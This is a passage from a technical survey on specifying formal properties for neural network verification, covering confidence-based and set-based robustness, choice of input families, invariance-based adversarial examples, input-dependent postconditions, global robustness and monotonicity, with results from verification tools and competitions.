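A proof gives the full guarantee: no wrong answer in the family has a confidence of 80% or more. A counterexample guarantees less, because a gap of 1.39 ensures only the lower limit. With ten classes, that is 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.25), or about 31%, which occurs when all nine losing classes tie. The lower limit falls quickly as the number of classes grows:

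| τ | δ | Lowest possible confidence, 10 classes | 43 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.41 | 14% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80 | 1.39 | 31% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 90 | 2.20 | 50% | 18% | 0.9% |
| 95 | 2.94 | 68% | 31% | 1.9% |

The user can compute a counterexample's actual confidence by running the network. If it is below τ, the original claim is still unresolved, because another input might produce a more confident error.

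*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), which compares pairs of runs, gives a formula for the greatest distance between these two limits. Apart from a small extra term, the distance is (m − 2) / (√(m − 1) + 1)², where m is the number of classes. This comes to 50 percentage points for ten classes and 94 for a thousand.

For strong robustness, the gap has to guarantee a minimum confidence, so Afzal and colleagues use the lower limit:

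δ = −ln((100/τ2 − 1) / (m − 1)).

With ten classes and τ2 = 40, c must lead by 1.79, so a reported failure may have a confidence of up to 86%, more than double the threshold.

Smoothness uses both limits, which can contradict each other. For the truck at 51% with τ = 10, the confidence must stay between 41% and 61%. The formulas convert this range into a requirement that the lead be both more than 1.83 and less than 0.45. No output can satisfy that, so the check fails even at the seed.

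Afzal and colleagues report that almost 99% of their MNIST cases violated smoothness. But every MNIST seed had a confidence below 57.5%, and with ten classes and τ = 10, all such seeds violate the formulas even when the input is unchanged. If the tests used the formulas as published, the failures at that threshold don't show how smooth the networks are.

### Reducing the condition to one output

Relaxed robustness fails when an "or" of several "and" groups holds, with one group for each wrong class. Relaxed top-K robustness fails when an "and" of several "or" groups holds. With ten classes and K = 2, rewriting this second condition as an "or" of "and" groups gives 9 × 16 = 144 groups. Adding layers to the network can instead combine all the conditions into one new output, so that the verifier has a single inequality to check.

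Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, had already shown how to do this exactly, with layers that compute maximums. A verifier that accepts only ReLUs can use a formula from Bunel and colleagues' later paper:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − l) + l,

where l is any number that b never falls below.

Afzal and colleagues' construction doesn't need l, but it has a small error, which the user controls through a positive number η. For relaxed robustness, write each condition for failure as L ≤ 0. For every group of k conditions joined by "and", the added layers compute

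u = sum of ReLU(L + η/k).

If all k conditions are true, each term is at most η/k, so u is at most η. The layers then combine the groups:

y = sum of ReLU(2η − u).

If any group has u ≤ η, y is at least η. So if the verifier proves y < η for the whole family, no group of failure conditions can be met and the postcondition holds.

For the small network with A as the seed's class, τ = 80 and η = 0.01, the layers compute

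u_B = ReLU(A − B + 1.391) + ReLU(C − B + 1.391)

u_C = ReLU(A − C + 1.391) + ReLU(B − C + 1.391)

y = ReLU(0.02 − u_B) + ReLU(0.02 − u_C)

The constant 1.391 is δ + η/2. The first row below is the familiar counterexample to class invariance, (0.7, 0.3), and the other two rows use invented scores.

| A, B, C | u_B | u_C | y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, 1.6, 0 | 1.191 | 5.782 | 0 | holds |
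| 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 4.782 | 0.02 | fails |
| 0, 1.382, −1 | 0.009 | 6.164 | 0.011 | fails |

In the last row, B's lead is slightly below δ, so the reported failure is false. Afzal and colleagues prove that, for some group of conditions, such an output misses each condition by at most 2η. They used η = 0.0001, which makes this error negligible compared with the error from replacing softmax.

The number of added nodes grows only in proportion to the length of the condition. But the construction can leave gradient-based attacks with no direction to follow. Unless an output is within 2η of meeting a whole group, y is exactly 0, and small changes to the input leave it at 0. Bunel and colleagues' maximums avoid this problem because they preserve the distance from failure.

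A small η would also conflict with the competition's rule for counterexamples, which allows an output error of 0.0001. With η = 0.0001, an output of y = 0 would be close enough to count as a failure. Multiplying y and its threshold by a large constant avoids this problem.

### What the experiments found

Afzal and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on networks and properties from the 2021 to 2024 competitions. They report 8,870 benchmarks, but their appendix lists 458 network-property pairs. They presumably counted many pairs several times, for different postconditions and thresholds.

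| Data | Networks | Activation units per network | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 512 to 1,536 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 3,170 to 62,460 | 305 |
| German traffic signs | 3 | not given | 45 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 1 | 13.16 million | 18 |

For relaxed robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, raising τ produced more proofs, fewer counterexamples and fewer timeouts. The results appear only as bar charts, without exact counts.

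On ImageNet, α,β-CROWN proved class invariance for 6 of the 18 pairs, found one counterexample and timed out on 11. In the counterexample, the network's prediction changed from carpenter's kit, with 94% confidence, to abacus, with 38%. With the relaxed postcondition, α,β-CROWN timed out on this case at τ = 60 and 80 and proved it at 90 and 95. It still timed out on the other 11 at every threshold. α,β-CROWN did better in the 2026 competition, with 18 proofs, perhaps because the competition's properties rule out only one particular wrong class per image.

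The set-based postconditions have exact percentages, which correspond to the following counts for the 395 MNIST and CIFAR-10 pairs. K is 2 throughout.

| Postcondition | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class invariance | 283 | 62 | 50 |
| Relaxed top-2 | 231 | 37 | 127 |
| Affinity | 233 | 45 | 117 |

The table omits plain top-2 robustness because its published percentages are inconsistent. The share of violations is 23.4% for MNIST and 13.48% for CIFAR-10, but the combined share is 13.39%, which is lower than both.

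Every pair that satisfies class invariance must also satisfy the two relaxed conditions, so at least 283 claims in each of the lower rows are true, but the verifier proved about 50 fewer. Afzal and colleagues attribute the gap to the added layers and the mixture of "and" and "or". A user would do better to check class invariance first and try a relaxed condition only on the remaining 112 pairs.

Afzal and colleagues compared the added layers with a direct encoding by giving Marabou the same postconditions in both forms. Marabou timed out less often with the layers, and α,β-CROWN with the layers did better still. Marabou ran out of memory on many CIFAR-10 cases, so the comparison covers only the small MNIST networks. It also leaves out α,β-CROWN's own handling of "and" and "or", the alternative most users of that tool would consider.

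### When is it safe to ignore an error?

A low-confidence error is harmless only if the rest of the system treats it differently from a confident one. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian only when "pedestrian" has the highest score. If the network outputs "shadow" with 24% confidence, the car doesn't brake, even though relaxed robustness permits that output.

The postcondition makes more sense for a system that refuses to act on uncertain answers and has a safe alternative, such as asking a person. The software can reject any answer whose score leads by less than 1.39. A proof then rules out exactly the wrong answers that the software would accept, with no approximation of softmax. But the proof doesn't limit how often the software rejects an answer, so an attacker might still force it to ask for help constantly.

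A percentage threshold also raises the problem of calibration. A network is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and softmax doesn't ensure this. Dividing all the scores by 10 leaves every answer and the test accuracy unchanged, but a wrong class that led by 10 now leads by 1, which is too little to violate relaxed robustness at τ = 80.

The small network passes for this reason. B's lead over A is 1 − 2h2, which never exceeds 1, and C never overtakes A. Relaxed robustness at τ = 80 therefore holds around every seed in class A, however far the inputs move. Confidence was also low in the MNIST networks. It was always below 57.5% for the seeds, and only about 23% in two published examples, so a threshold of 80% allows errors made with more confidence than the correct answers. Strong robustness with τ1 = 57.5 exempted all 90 MNIST pairs.

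The traffic-sign networks have the opposite problem. They classified every seed with 100% confidence, yet α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 42 of the 45 pairs and timed out on the other three. Raising τ as far as 98 didn't change any verdicts. In one case, a network classified an 80 km/h sign as a 120 km/h sign with 99.99% confidence, so a system that requested help only when confidence was low would have accepted the wrong answer.

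Allowing a set of classes avoids percentages, but someone has to decide which confusions are harmless. Leino and Fredrikson make a good case for allowing sets on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten classes. A picture of a road through a field can reasonably be "highway" or "annual crop", but has only one official label. Their ordinary network was both correct and provably class-invariant on 74.9% of test images. Allowing confusion with "highway" and "river" raised the corresponding figure to 79.8%, and also allowing confusion between the two crop classes raised it to 81.9%. Much of the gain comes from the more lenient test, so it doesn't mean that the networks were better.

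For a network that controls something, similar appearance is a poor reason to group classes. Signs for 80 and 120 km/h look alike but require different speeds. Leino and Fredrikson's groups for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance task have a related problem, because they allow the advice to change by one step to the left or right. One step from "left" could be "hard left", which may be harmless, or "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft should not turn.

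## Over which family of inputs must the predicate hold?

The same postcondition can be a mild demand or a severe one, depending on the inputs it covers. Suppose a photograph shows a road that bends to the right, and the postcondition is s ≥ 0, which forbids steering to the left. A user can generalise from that photograph in at least four ways:

| Family | Free variables | What a proof of s ≥ 0 rules out |
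|---|---|---|
| Pixel ball | One per colour value | Steering left because of small, separate errors in the pixels of this photograph |
| Brightness and contrast | 2 | Steering left because this photograph is lighter, darker or flatter |
| Generated images | 4 or 8 in the studies below | Steering left on any image that a generator can produce for such a road |
| Images picked out by a classifier | All the pixels, or the values in a late layer | Steering left on any image that a second network labels "bends right" |

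A user can also define the family as blends of a clear photograph and a degraded one of the same road, or have a tool compute the family from the postcondition.

### Pixel balls

Most examples so far let every input move independently by up to a radius ε:

seed_i − ε ≤ x_i ≤ seed_i + ε for every input i.

Researchers call this set a ball, though it is shaped like a box. Every colour value is a free variable, so an MNIST digit has 784 variables and a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000. Other balls limit the straight-line distance from the seed, or the number of pixels that change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both the distance measure and the radius as part of the specification.

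Small independent changes can add up. If each of a network's 784 input pixels has a weight of 0.01 in the margin and the radius is 0.1, changing one pixel can lower the margin by 0.001, but changing all 784 can lower it by 0.784.

The pixel ball is a severe test because it lets each pixel change independently. This helps explain why Neurify's steering limit failed far more often under independent pixel changes than under equal changes in brightness. Many images in the ball are unlike anything a camera would record, yet the ball leaves out ordinary changes. If a cloud darkens a scene by 20%, the white pixels lose 0.2 of the full range, far outside a ball of radius 8/255, or about 0.03.

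### Brightness, contrast and rotation

A user who cares about clouds can describe the change itself. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, write a change of brightness b and contrast c as

x' = min(max((1 + c) × x + b, 0), 1),

where x is a pixel's value between 0 and 1. With b = 0.1 and c = 0.2, a grey pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.7, and a bright pixel of 0.9 stops at 1. The same b and c apply to every pixel, so the family has two free variables however large the image is.

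Clipping a value v to the range [0, 1] is the same as computing ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1), so the formula can be added as an extra layer in front of the network. The verifier then checks the same postcondition on the longer network, whose inputs are b and c. A pixel ball can be handled the same way, with one parameter for each pixel.

Rotation has a single free variable, the angle θ. To find the new value of the pixel at (i, j), measured from the centre of the image, the formula looks up the point

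i' = i cos θ − j sin θ, j' = j cos θ + i sin θ

in the original image and averages the pixels around it. A pixel at distance d from that point has the weight max(0, 1 − d).

Even with one free variable, rotation is hard to verify. As the image turns, each original pixel's weight is zero at most angles and jumps up briefly, so linear bounds over a wide range of angles are very loose. Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that if a single pass of linear bounds certifies a set of rotated images, it certifies every blend of them. Some blends can look like a different class. The range of angles therefore has to be split, and Mohapatra and colleagues use steps of half a degree, each divided into 100 smaller pieces.

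The table gives average angles in degrees over 200 test images. The last column is the angle at which a search found a wrong answer.

| Network | Proved without splitting | Proved with splitting | Broken by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.627 | 46.2 | 51.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.171 | 43.3 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.006 | 14.8 | 37.5 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008 | 10.7 | 30.8 |
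| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.041 | 31.5 | 33.4 |

The test used "random targeted attacks", so each proof presumably rules out one randomly chosen wrong class, not all of them.

The study also found that a verifier could certify much less when the user enclosed such a family in pixel ranges and dropped the formula. For the traffic-sign network, the average change in lightness that could be certified was 0.332 with the extra layer and splitting, but only 0.005 with a separate range for each pixel. The pixel ranges include images in which one pixel brightens while its neighbour darkens, which a change in lightness never produces.

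A proof over b and c doesn't cover glare from headlamps or a shadow across half the road, since these change only part of the image. A proof over θ doesn't quite cover a tilted camera, because the camera captures new scenery in the corners, where the formula extends the edge pixels instead.

### Images from a generator

No such formula describes all the views along a road. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to model the range of real images mathematically, and researchers instead use a generative model, a network trained to turn a few numbers into a realistic image.

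Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied the idea to a light aircraft that steers itself along a runway with a wing camera. The controller reads an image of 8 by 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, in metres, and its heading error, θ, in degrees. The steering angle is then

s = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

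At 5 metres from the centre line and with no heading error, a correct estimate gives −3.7 degrees, which turns the aircraft back towards the middle. The generator G takes p, θ and two further numbers, z1 and z2, which account for differences such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Joining it to the controller gives a network with four inputs in place of 128:

s = N(G(p, θ, z1, z2)).

The input family is every image that G can produce for a given range of positions and headings. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, computed the smallest and largest steering angle for each, and used the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. For starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre line. Some starts close to the edge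 and pointing outwards remained unproved.

This holds only for images the generator can produce. The generator often produced flawed images at the ends of the ranges for z1 and z2, so the study cut both ranges from ±1 to ±0.8. This removed 36% of the combinations of z1 and z2 but hardly affected how well the generator matched the training images.

Katz and colleagues measured the match by calculating the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. An earlier generator did badly because it produced only views between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would not have covered views with a dash in them. But the measure can't detect a gap in the training images themselves, which came from a flight simulator and a single 200-metre stretch of runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

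Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, let a network choose the variables. An encoder compresses each simulated road image from 5,120 pixels to eight numbers, and a decoder D turns eight numbers back into an image. For each range of steering values, the method collects the codes of the images that belong to it and wraps them in a flat-sided region C. One of the postconditions, in the simulator's steering units, is

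for every z in C, 0.1 ≤ N(D(z)) ≤ 0.4.

For two controllers and five postconditions, α,β-CROWN proved all ten claims on clean images, each in under a second. A direct check with a range for every pixel took 3 to 5 seconds on the claims compared. When brightness changes or motion blur were added to the images, the tool proved 45 of 50 claims. Four of the five unproved claims concerned the range from 0.1 to 0.4. The paper uses "SAT" to mean that the property holds, the opposite of the competition's convention. It uses "UNSAT" for any claim the tool didn't prove, so the five unproved claims need not all be real violations.

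The paper's formula builds each region from images selected by the controller's own output. If the controller steers left on a right-hand bend, that image joins the family for left turns, where the predicate requires the wrong answer. The controller therefore passes on every original image by construction, and the proof tests it only on the decoded images in between. Elsewhere the paper avoids this problem by labelling images with the steering recorded by the simulator's autopilot. Only these labels support the paper's claim that the controller "always predicts a RIGHT turn" when the image shows one. With either method, the region excludes codes more than two standard deviations from the average, and so leaves out the least typical roads.

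### Families picked out by a classifier

Another way to cover "every image in which the road bends right" is to train a network to recognise such images. Cheng, Huang and colleagues did this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) for a network Audi developed that turns a camera image into the next point and direction for a car to follow.

Their classifier h doesn't look at the image. It reads the values v in one of the driving network's last layers, and the remaining layers R turn the same values into the driving output. The claim is

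for every v in S, if h(v) = "bends right", then R(v) does not steer far left.

The free variables are the values in that layer (five in the paper's diagram). The verifier can ignore the earlier layers, which makes the method feasible for very large networks.

If S contained everything the earlier layers can produce, the proof would cover every image that h accepts, but such a set is usually too wide to prove anything. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training images, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway in varying weather and lanes. They also recorded differences between neighbouring neurons. If a neuron ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 in training, S restricts it to that range, and a monitor in the car must give a warning whenever the value falls outside it.

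On these conditions, the verifier proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. It could not prove the same for steering straight ahead, and Cheng and colleagues suspect a limitation of the network itself. The verifier may have found layer values that no photograph produces, so the missing proof doesn't show that any photograph would make the network suggest steering straight ahead at a right bend. The unproved claim is the more useful one, since a car that drives straight on at a bend also leaves its lane.

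The classifier h can also make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend but h rejects it, and they give the proof a guarantee of 1 − γ. This can overstate the share of right-hand bends the proof covers, because γ is measured over all images. If 10% of all images show a right-hand bend and h misses 5% of those, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%, but the proof covers only 95% of right-hand bends.

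This method cannot handle some families of inputs. For "there is traffic in the next lane", the classifier did little better than chance. According to the study, this is because the last layers discard whatever the network doesn't need for its output.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a separate detector that reads the image directly. Their example is a car that must slow down at a stop sign. Nobody can list the pixel patterns of all stop signs, but with a stop-sign detector g and a driving network f, the requirement becomes

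if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Since g(x) is an output, the "if" part belongs in the postcondition, as with the drone's collision probability. The precondition allows every possible image.

The stop sign is only an illustration. The experiments used small classifiers of traffic signs and digits, and required the answer c whenever a detector for class c output "yes". Each data set had ten classes and five pairs of networks per class, which gave 50 tasks. The tool proved all 50 on traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. On digits, it found counterexamples for 49 tasks and timed out on the other.

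The proofs are only as informative as the detector. One that never said "yes" would make the requirement true of any classifier, and a snow-covered stop sign that the detector misses is outside the family. The counterexamples are ambiguous too, because the tool may have found meaningless noise that the detector takes for a digit. To exclude such inputs, Xie and colleagues suggest an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which does well only on familiar kinds of image. The postcondition then applies only if

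the distance between x and the autoencoder's copy of x is at most ε.

When this condition was combined with a requirement of high confidence, the tool found counterexamples in all 2,000 tasks, so the postcondition failed even on the restricted family of inputs.

Xie and colleagues advise training the detector on different data from the main network, and preferably with a different design, so that the two don't make the same errors. The Audi classifier isn't independent in this way. If the driving network's early layers fail to detect a bend, the classifier can't detect it either.

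### When the true class changes inside the family

Class invariance assumes that every input in the family deserves the same label. Suppose people label an input to the small network as A if x1 − x2 is greater than 0.7, and as B otherwise. The seed (1, 0) is then an A, but if each coordinate can change by up to 0.2, the family also includes (0.8, 0.2), which is a B. The small network outputs A for the whole family and so satisfies the postcondition, while a network that always matched people's labels would violate it. The postcondition is therefore reasonable only if each coordinate changes by less than 0.15.

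Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this happens with real images. They tried to turn MNIST digits into other digits without leaving the pixel ball. A program searched for a training image of another class, aligned it with the original image and moved the original's pixels towards it. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an editor that kept them inside the ball. Forty people then labelled the results. An attempt counted as a success if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit.

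| Radius (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The network tested on the images with a radius of 0.4 had a certified accuracy of at least 87% at that radius. It returned the original label for 96% of the program's 100 images but agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proofs were correct, but they guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same even when people saw a different digit.

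Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so neither the training set nor the test set contains anything like the altered digits. A network can therefore rely on clues that work only in MNIST. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 there, even after changes of 0.4, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8.

The objection is strongest for large radii. A radius of 0.4 is 102/255, whereas the competition uses 2/255 or 8/255 for its CIFAR-10 networks. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark goes up to 15/255, which is close enough to 16/255 that somebody should look at what such changes can do to a sign.

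### Replies to the objection

The simplest response is to reduce the radius, and Tramèr and colleagues call for more careful choices. But the safe radius differs from image to image, and a ball small enough for every image excludes many harmless changes. A better measure of distance won't fully solve this. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a program could classify any image by finding the nearest labelled example, so designing such a measure is as hard as the original task. A user of a verifier can settle for a family of inputs in which the correct label doesn't change, and can test a proposed radius by asking people to try to change an image's correct label with hand edits that stay within it.

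Another reply is to choose a different family, such as changes in brightness and contrast, which cannot add a stroke to a 3. The limits still need thought, since a contrast change of c = −1 turns every image into a uniform grey. Hue is riskier, because a shift of 120 degrees turns red into green or blue. On German traffic signs, a red border usually marks a prohibition or a warning, while blue marks an instruction, so it isn't obvious that a network should ignore such a change. Mohapatra and colleagues certified their traffic-sign network for an average hue shift of about 139 degrees (2.31 on a scale where 6 is the whole colour wheel).

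Training can also reduce the conflict. Tramèr and colleagues found that the labels from networks trained on slightly rotated and shifted digits matched people's labels more often, although those trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained an MNIST network on both kinds of altered image at once. The table shows how often each network gave the right answer.

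| Training | Unaltered digits | Altered, same true class | Altered, new true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| With same-class alterations | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| With both kinds | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The last two columns are each based on 100 images. Because the program's own labels were often wrong, ten volunteers labelled 500 of its images for the training. After training with those labels, one network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

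This gives a better compromise between the two kinds of error, but it doesn't fix the postcondition. If an alteration within the permitted radius turns one digit into another and the network correctly changes its label, a verifier that checks class invariance will still report a counterexample.

The remaining option is to change the postcondition. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) distinguishes "constant-in-the-ball" robustness, which is class invariance around a correctly labelled seed, from "exact-in-the-ball" robustness, which requires the network to give each input its own true label. The exact version removes the conflict, since a 3 that has become a 5 should now be classified as a 5. But the verifier then needs the true label of every input in the family, not just the seed. A detector like the one Xie and colleagues use could supply these labels,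 but the proof would then show only that two networks agree, and would not rule out mistakes they share.

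## What if the right output changes with the input?

The correct class can change within a family of images, and the correct steering angle changes even more easily. If a family includes views from half a metre further to the right, or of a sharper bend, a good driver would steer differently in each. A postcondition Q(y) depends only on the output y, so it can't require different outputs for different inputs. The user needs a condition Q(x, y) on both the input and its output.

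### A limit that moves with the car

Suppose two numbers describe each image: p, the car's distance to the right of the lane's centre in metres, and b, the steering angle that the bend requires of a centred car. Let the right angle be

r = b − 6p degrees,

so a car one metre too far to the right has to steer 6 degrees further left. The seed shows a centred car on a straight road, where r is 0. The table compares a constant limit, −4 ≤ s ≤ 4, with a moving one, r − 2 ≤ s ≤ r + 2.

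| p | b | Right angle r | Network's angle s | Constant limit | Moving limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | holds | holds |
| 1 | 0 | −6 | −6 | fails | holds |
| 1 | 0 | −6 | 3 | holds | fails |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | fails | holds |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | holds | fails |

In the second row, the car corrects its position perfectly but violates the constant limit. In the third row, the car is a metre too far to the right and steers further right, yet it satisfies the limit.

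A wider limit doesn't solve the problem. If p runs from −1 to 1 and b from −6 to 6, the correct angle runs from −12 to 12 degrees. A constant limit that allows every correct angle therefore also allows 12 degrees when the correct angle is −12.

A user can instead split the inputs into small sets, each with its own constant output interval. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark, cGAN, that does this. A generator produces a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. Each instance allows only a small range of requested distances, and the estimate must stay in a slightly wider interval with the same centre. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 instances, found counterexamples for 12 and left one unsolved.

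Using small pieces requires many checks. With steps of 0.1 metres for p and half a degree for b, the steering example needs 480 checks, and the correct steering angle still varies by 1.1 degrees within each piece.

### The LinearizeNN benchmark

LinearizeNN, another competition benchmark, uses a limit that moves with the input. It takes the aircraft-taxiing controller from the previous section, already joined to its image generator, which leaves four inputs. The proposers approximate this network with several linear models, one for each region of inputs. In each region, the postcondition is

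a · x + c + l ≤ N(x) ≤ a · x + c + u,

where a · x + c is the linear model's output, and l and u are the lower and upper margins.

The proposers wanted a VNN-LIB file to express this as a condition on outputs alone, so they changed the network. A skip connection carries the inputs past the other layers and places them beside the steering angle. One more linear layer can then compute the difference

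d = N(x) − (a · x + c),

which has to stay between the constants l and u. For example, if the linear model gives −4.6 degrees and the network returns −5, d is −0.4, which is within a margin of 0.5.

As with class margins, subtracting inside the network tightens the bounds. For example, suppose the small steering network s = 10 × (h1 − h2) has the seed (1, 0), changes of up to 0.2, and a right angle of 18 × x2. Interval arithmetic bounds s between −8 and 8 and the right angle between −3.6 and 3.6, so the difference could be as large as 11.6. Linear bounds reduce s to 20 × x2, so subtracting the right angle inside the network leaves 2 × x2, which never exceeds 0.4.

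In 2026, nine tools gave a verdict on all 60 instances, reporting 59 as proved and one as violated. One of the nine, SobolBox, gives "proofs" that are unsound by design, so only eight claim real ones. SuperSimple found the violation but proved only 14 instances, so most instances need more than a single pass of bounds. Splitting the input ranges can help a verifier a lot because there are only four inputs.

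These proofs show that the linear models are accurate substitutes for the controller, which makes the aircraft's motion easier to analyse. They don't show that the controller steers well, because the models approximate the network's behaviour. If the network steered towards the edge of the taxiway, an accurate linear model would do the same.

In VNN-LIB 2.0, an assertion can combine inputs and outputs, so the user doesn't have to add a skip connection to the network. For the small steering network, `(> (- S[0] (* 18.0 X[1])) 1.0)` describes outputs more than one degree above the correct steering angle.

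### Mirrored images

Nobody can write a formula for r that works on real photographs, but a user may still know how two answers should be related. Flipping an image left to right turns a right-hand bend into a left-hand one, so the steering angle should change sign. If m(x) is the mirrored image and t the tolerance, the postcondition is

|N(x) + N(m(x))| ≤ t.

Suppose the network returns 8 degrees on an image and −5 on its mirror image. The two angles should sum to 0 but sum to 3, so at least one is wrong by 1.5 degrees or more, although we can't tell which from this test.

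This condition is good for detecting a constant bias. A network that always steers 2 degrees too far to the right gives two angles that sum to 4 degrees. But the condition can't detect symmetrical errors, so a network that always steers the wrong way by the right amount passes even with t = 0. A good network may also fail the condition, since a mirrored photograph shows traffic on the wrong side of the road.

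If we treat flipping the sign of x2 as mirroring the input, the small steering network meets the mirror condition exactly, because h1 and h2 swap values and s becomes −s for every input.

### Global robustness

Class invariance covers the surroundings of one seed. A global version would cover every input:

for all x and x' that differ by at most δ in each coordinate, N gives x and x' the same class.

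When the right output changes with the input, no seed supplies a reference class. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that a counterexample is therefore a pair of inputs, so a single run can't reveal a failure. They call a condition that relates several runs a "hyperproperty".

No useful classifier can satisfy this condition. The small network with classes A, B and C answers A when x1 − x2 is above 0.5 and B when it is below. The inputs (0.751, 0.25) and (0.749, 0.25) are only 0.002 apart but get different classes, and for any positive δ, some pair like this is within δ of each other. More generally, a series of steps no longer than δ connects any two inputs. If a network satisfies the condition, its class can't change at any step, so it must give every input the same class.

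One way to repair the condition is to apply standard robustness to every pair of nearby inputs, so that no score may change by more than ε. In the small network, no score changes by more than 2δ, so with δ = 0.1 the condition holds everywhere for ε = 0.2. The top class can still switch between A and B at the boundary, but a class that leads by more than 0.4 keeps its lead. Lipschitz robustness can also be made global, and the condition then depends on both inputs and both outputs. The small network satisfies it with a constant of 2.

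Boetius and Leue also describe a classifier with an extra class that means "not robust here". A pair of inputs passes if both get the same class or if either gets the extra class. The small network would satisfy this for δ = 0.1 if it gave the extra class whenever x1 − x2 was between 0.4 and 0.6, because two inputs within 0.1 of each other in each coordinate can't lie on opposite sides of that strip. The extra class also lets a network leave images of pure noise unclassified. A network that gave every input the extra class would pass too, so the user needs to measure how often that class appears on real data.

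### Confidence thresholds

Confidence can do the same job without an extra class. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* introduced the first version in 2024, and Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, added a weaker one. Let κ be the confidence threshold. For all nearby x and x':

- asymmetric (2024): if the confidence on x is at least κ, the classes must match.
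- symmetric (2026): if the confidence on both x and x' is at least κ, the classes must match.

At a decision boundary, two classes tie for the highest confidence, so neither can exceed 50%. Setting κ above 50% therefore exempts pairs very close to the boundary. The table shows three pairs for the small network with κ = 60%. The second column gives δ, which is how much each coordinate may change.

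| x1 − x2 | δ | Answers | Same class required | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.01 | A 45%, B 45% | fails | holds | holds |
| 0.85 and 0.45 | 0.2 | A 60.5%, B 47% | fails | fails | holds |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.4 | A 62.5%, B 62.5% | fails | fails | fails |

For this network, the asymmetric condition holds over all inputs when δ is below about 0.17. The symmetric condition holds up to about 0.34, because inputs confidently classified as A are twice as far from those confidently classified as B as they are from the boundary.

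A network that can be very confident does not automatically satisfy either condition. To satisfy them, its confidence has to fall gradually as the input approaches a boundary and rise gradually on the other side. The traffic-sign network that changed its answer from 80 to 120 km/h, with at least 99.99% confidence both times, would violate both conditions at any threshold up to 99.99%.

Athavale and colleagues report that the asymmetric condition can fail even for networks that seem secure. Their weaker condition, like relaxed robustness, makes sense only if the system doesn't act on uncertain answers. Otherwise, the asymmetric condition is the one to prove.

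### Monotonicity

A user may know only the direction in which an output should move. The further right a car is, the further left it should steer, so s should never rise as p rises:

if x and x' are equal except that p' ≥ p, then N(x') ≤ N(x).

Requiring monotonicity catches the bad response in the first table without a formula for the right angle. On the straight road, the network steers 1 degree at p = 0 and 3 degrees at p = 1, so its output rises when it should fall. But a network that always returns 0 would also pass, so monotonicity works best alongside a limit on the angle.

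The words "equal except" are essential. Boetius and Leue's published formula requires only that the chosen input be at least as large in the second run as in the first, and leaves the other inputs free. When the chosen input is the same in both runs, the condition applies in both directions, so the two outputs must be equal. The output could therefore depend only on that one input. Copying the other inputs from the first run to the second restores the usual meaning.

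Several competition benchmarks include monotonicity. NN4Sys checks it for networks inside computer systems, such as one that estimates the size of a database query's result. It also limits the networks' prediction errors. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances. The Collins benchmark, about the remaining lifetime of aircraft parts, checks monotonicity only around recorded measurements. The output at the recorded point can then be treated as a constant, so one run should be enough.

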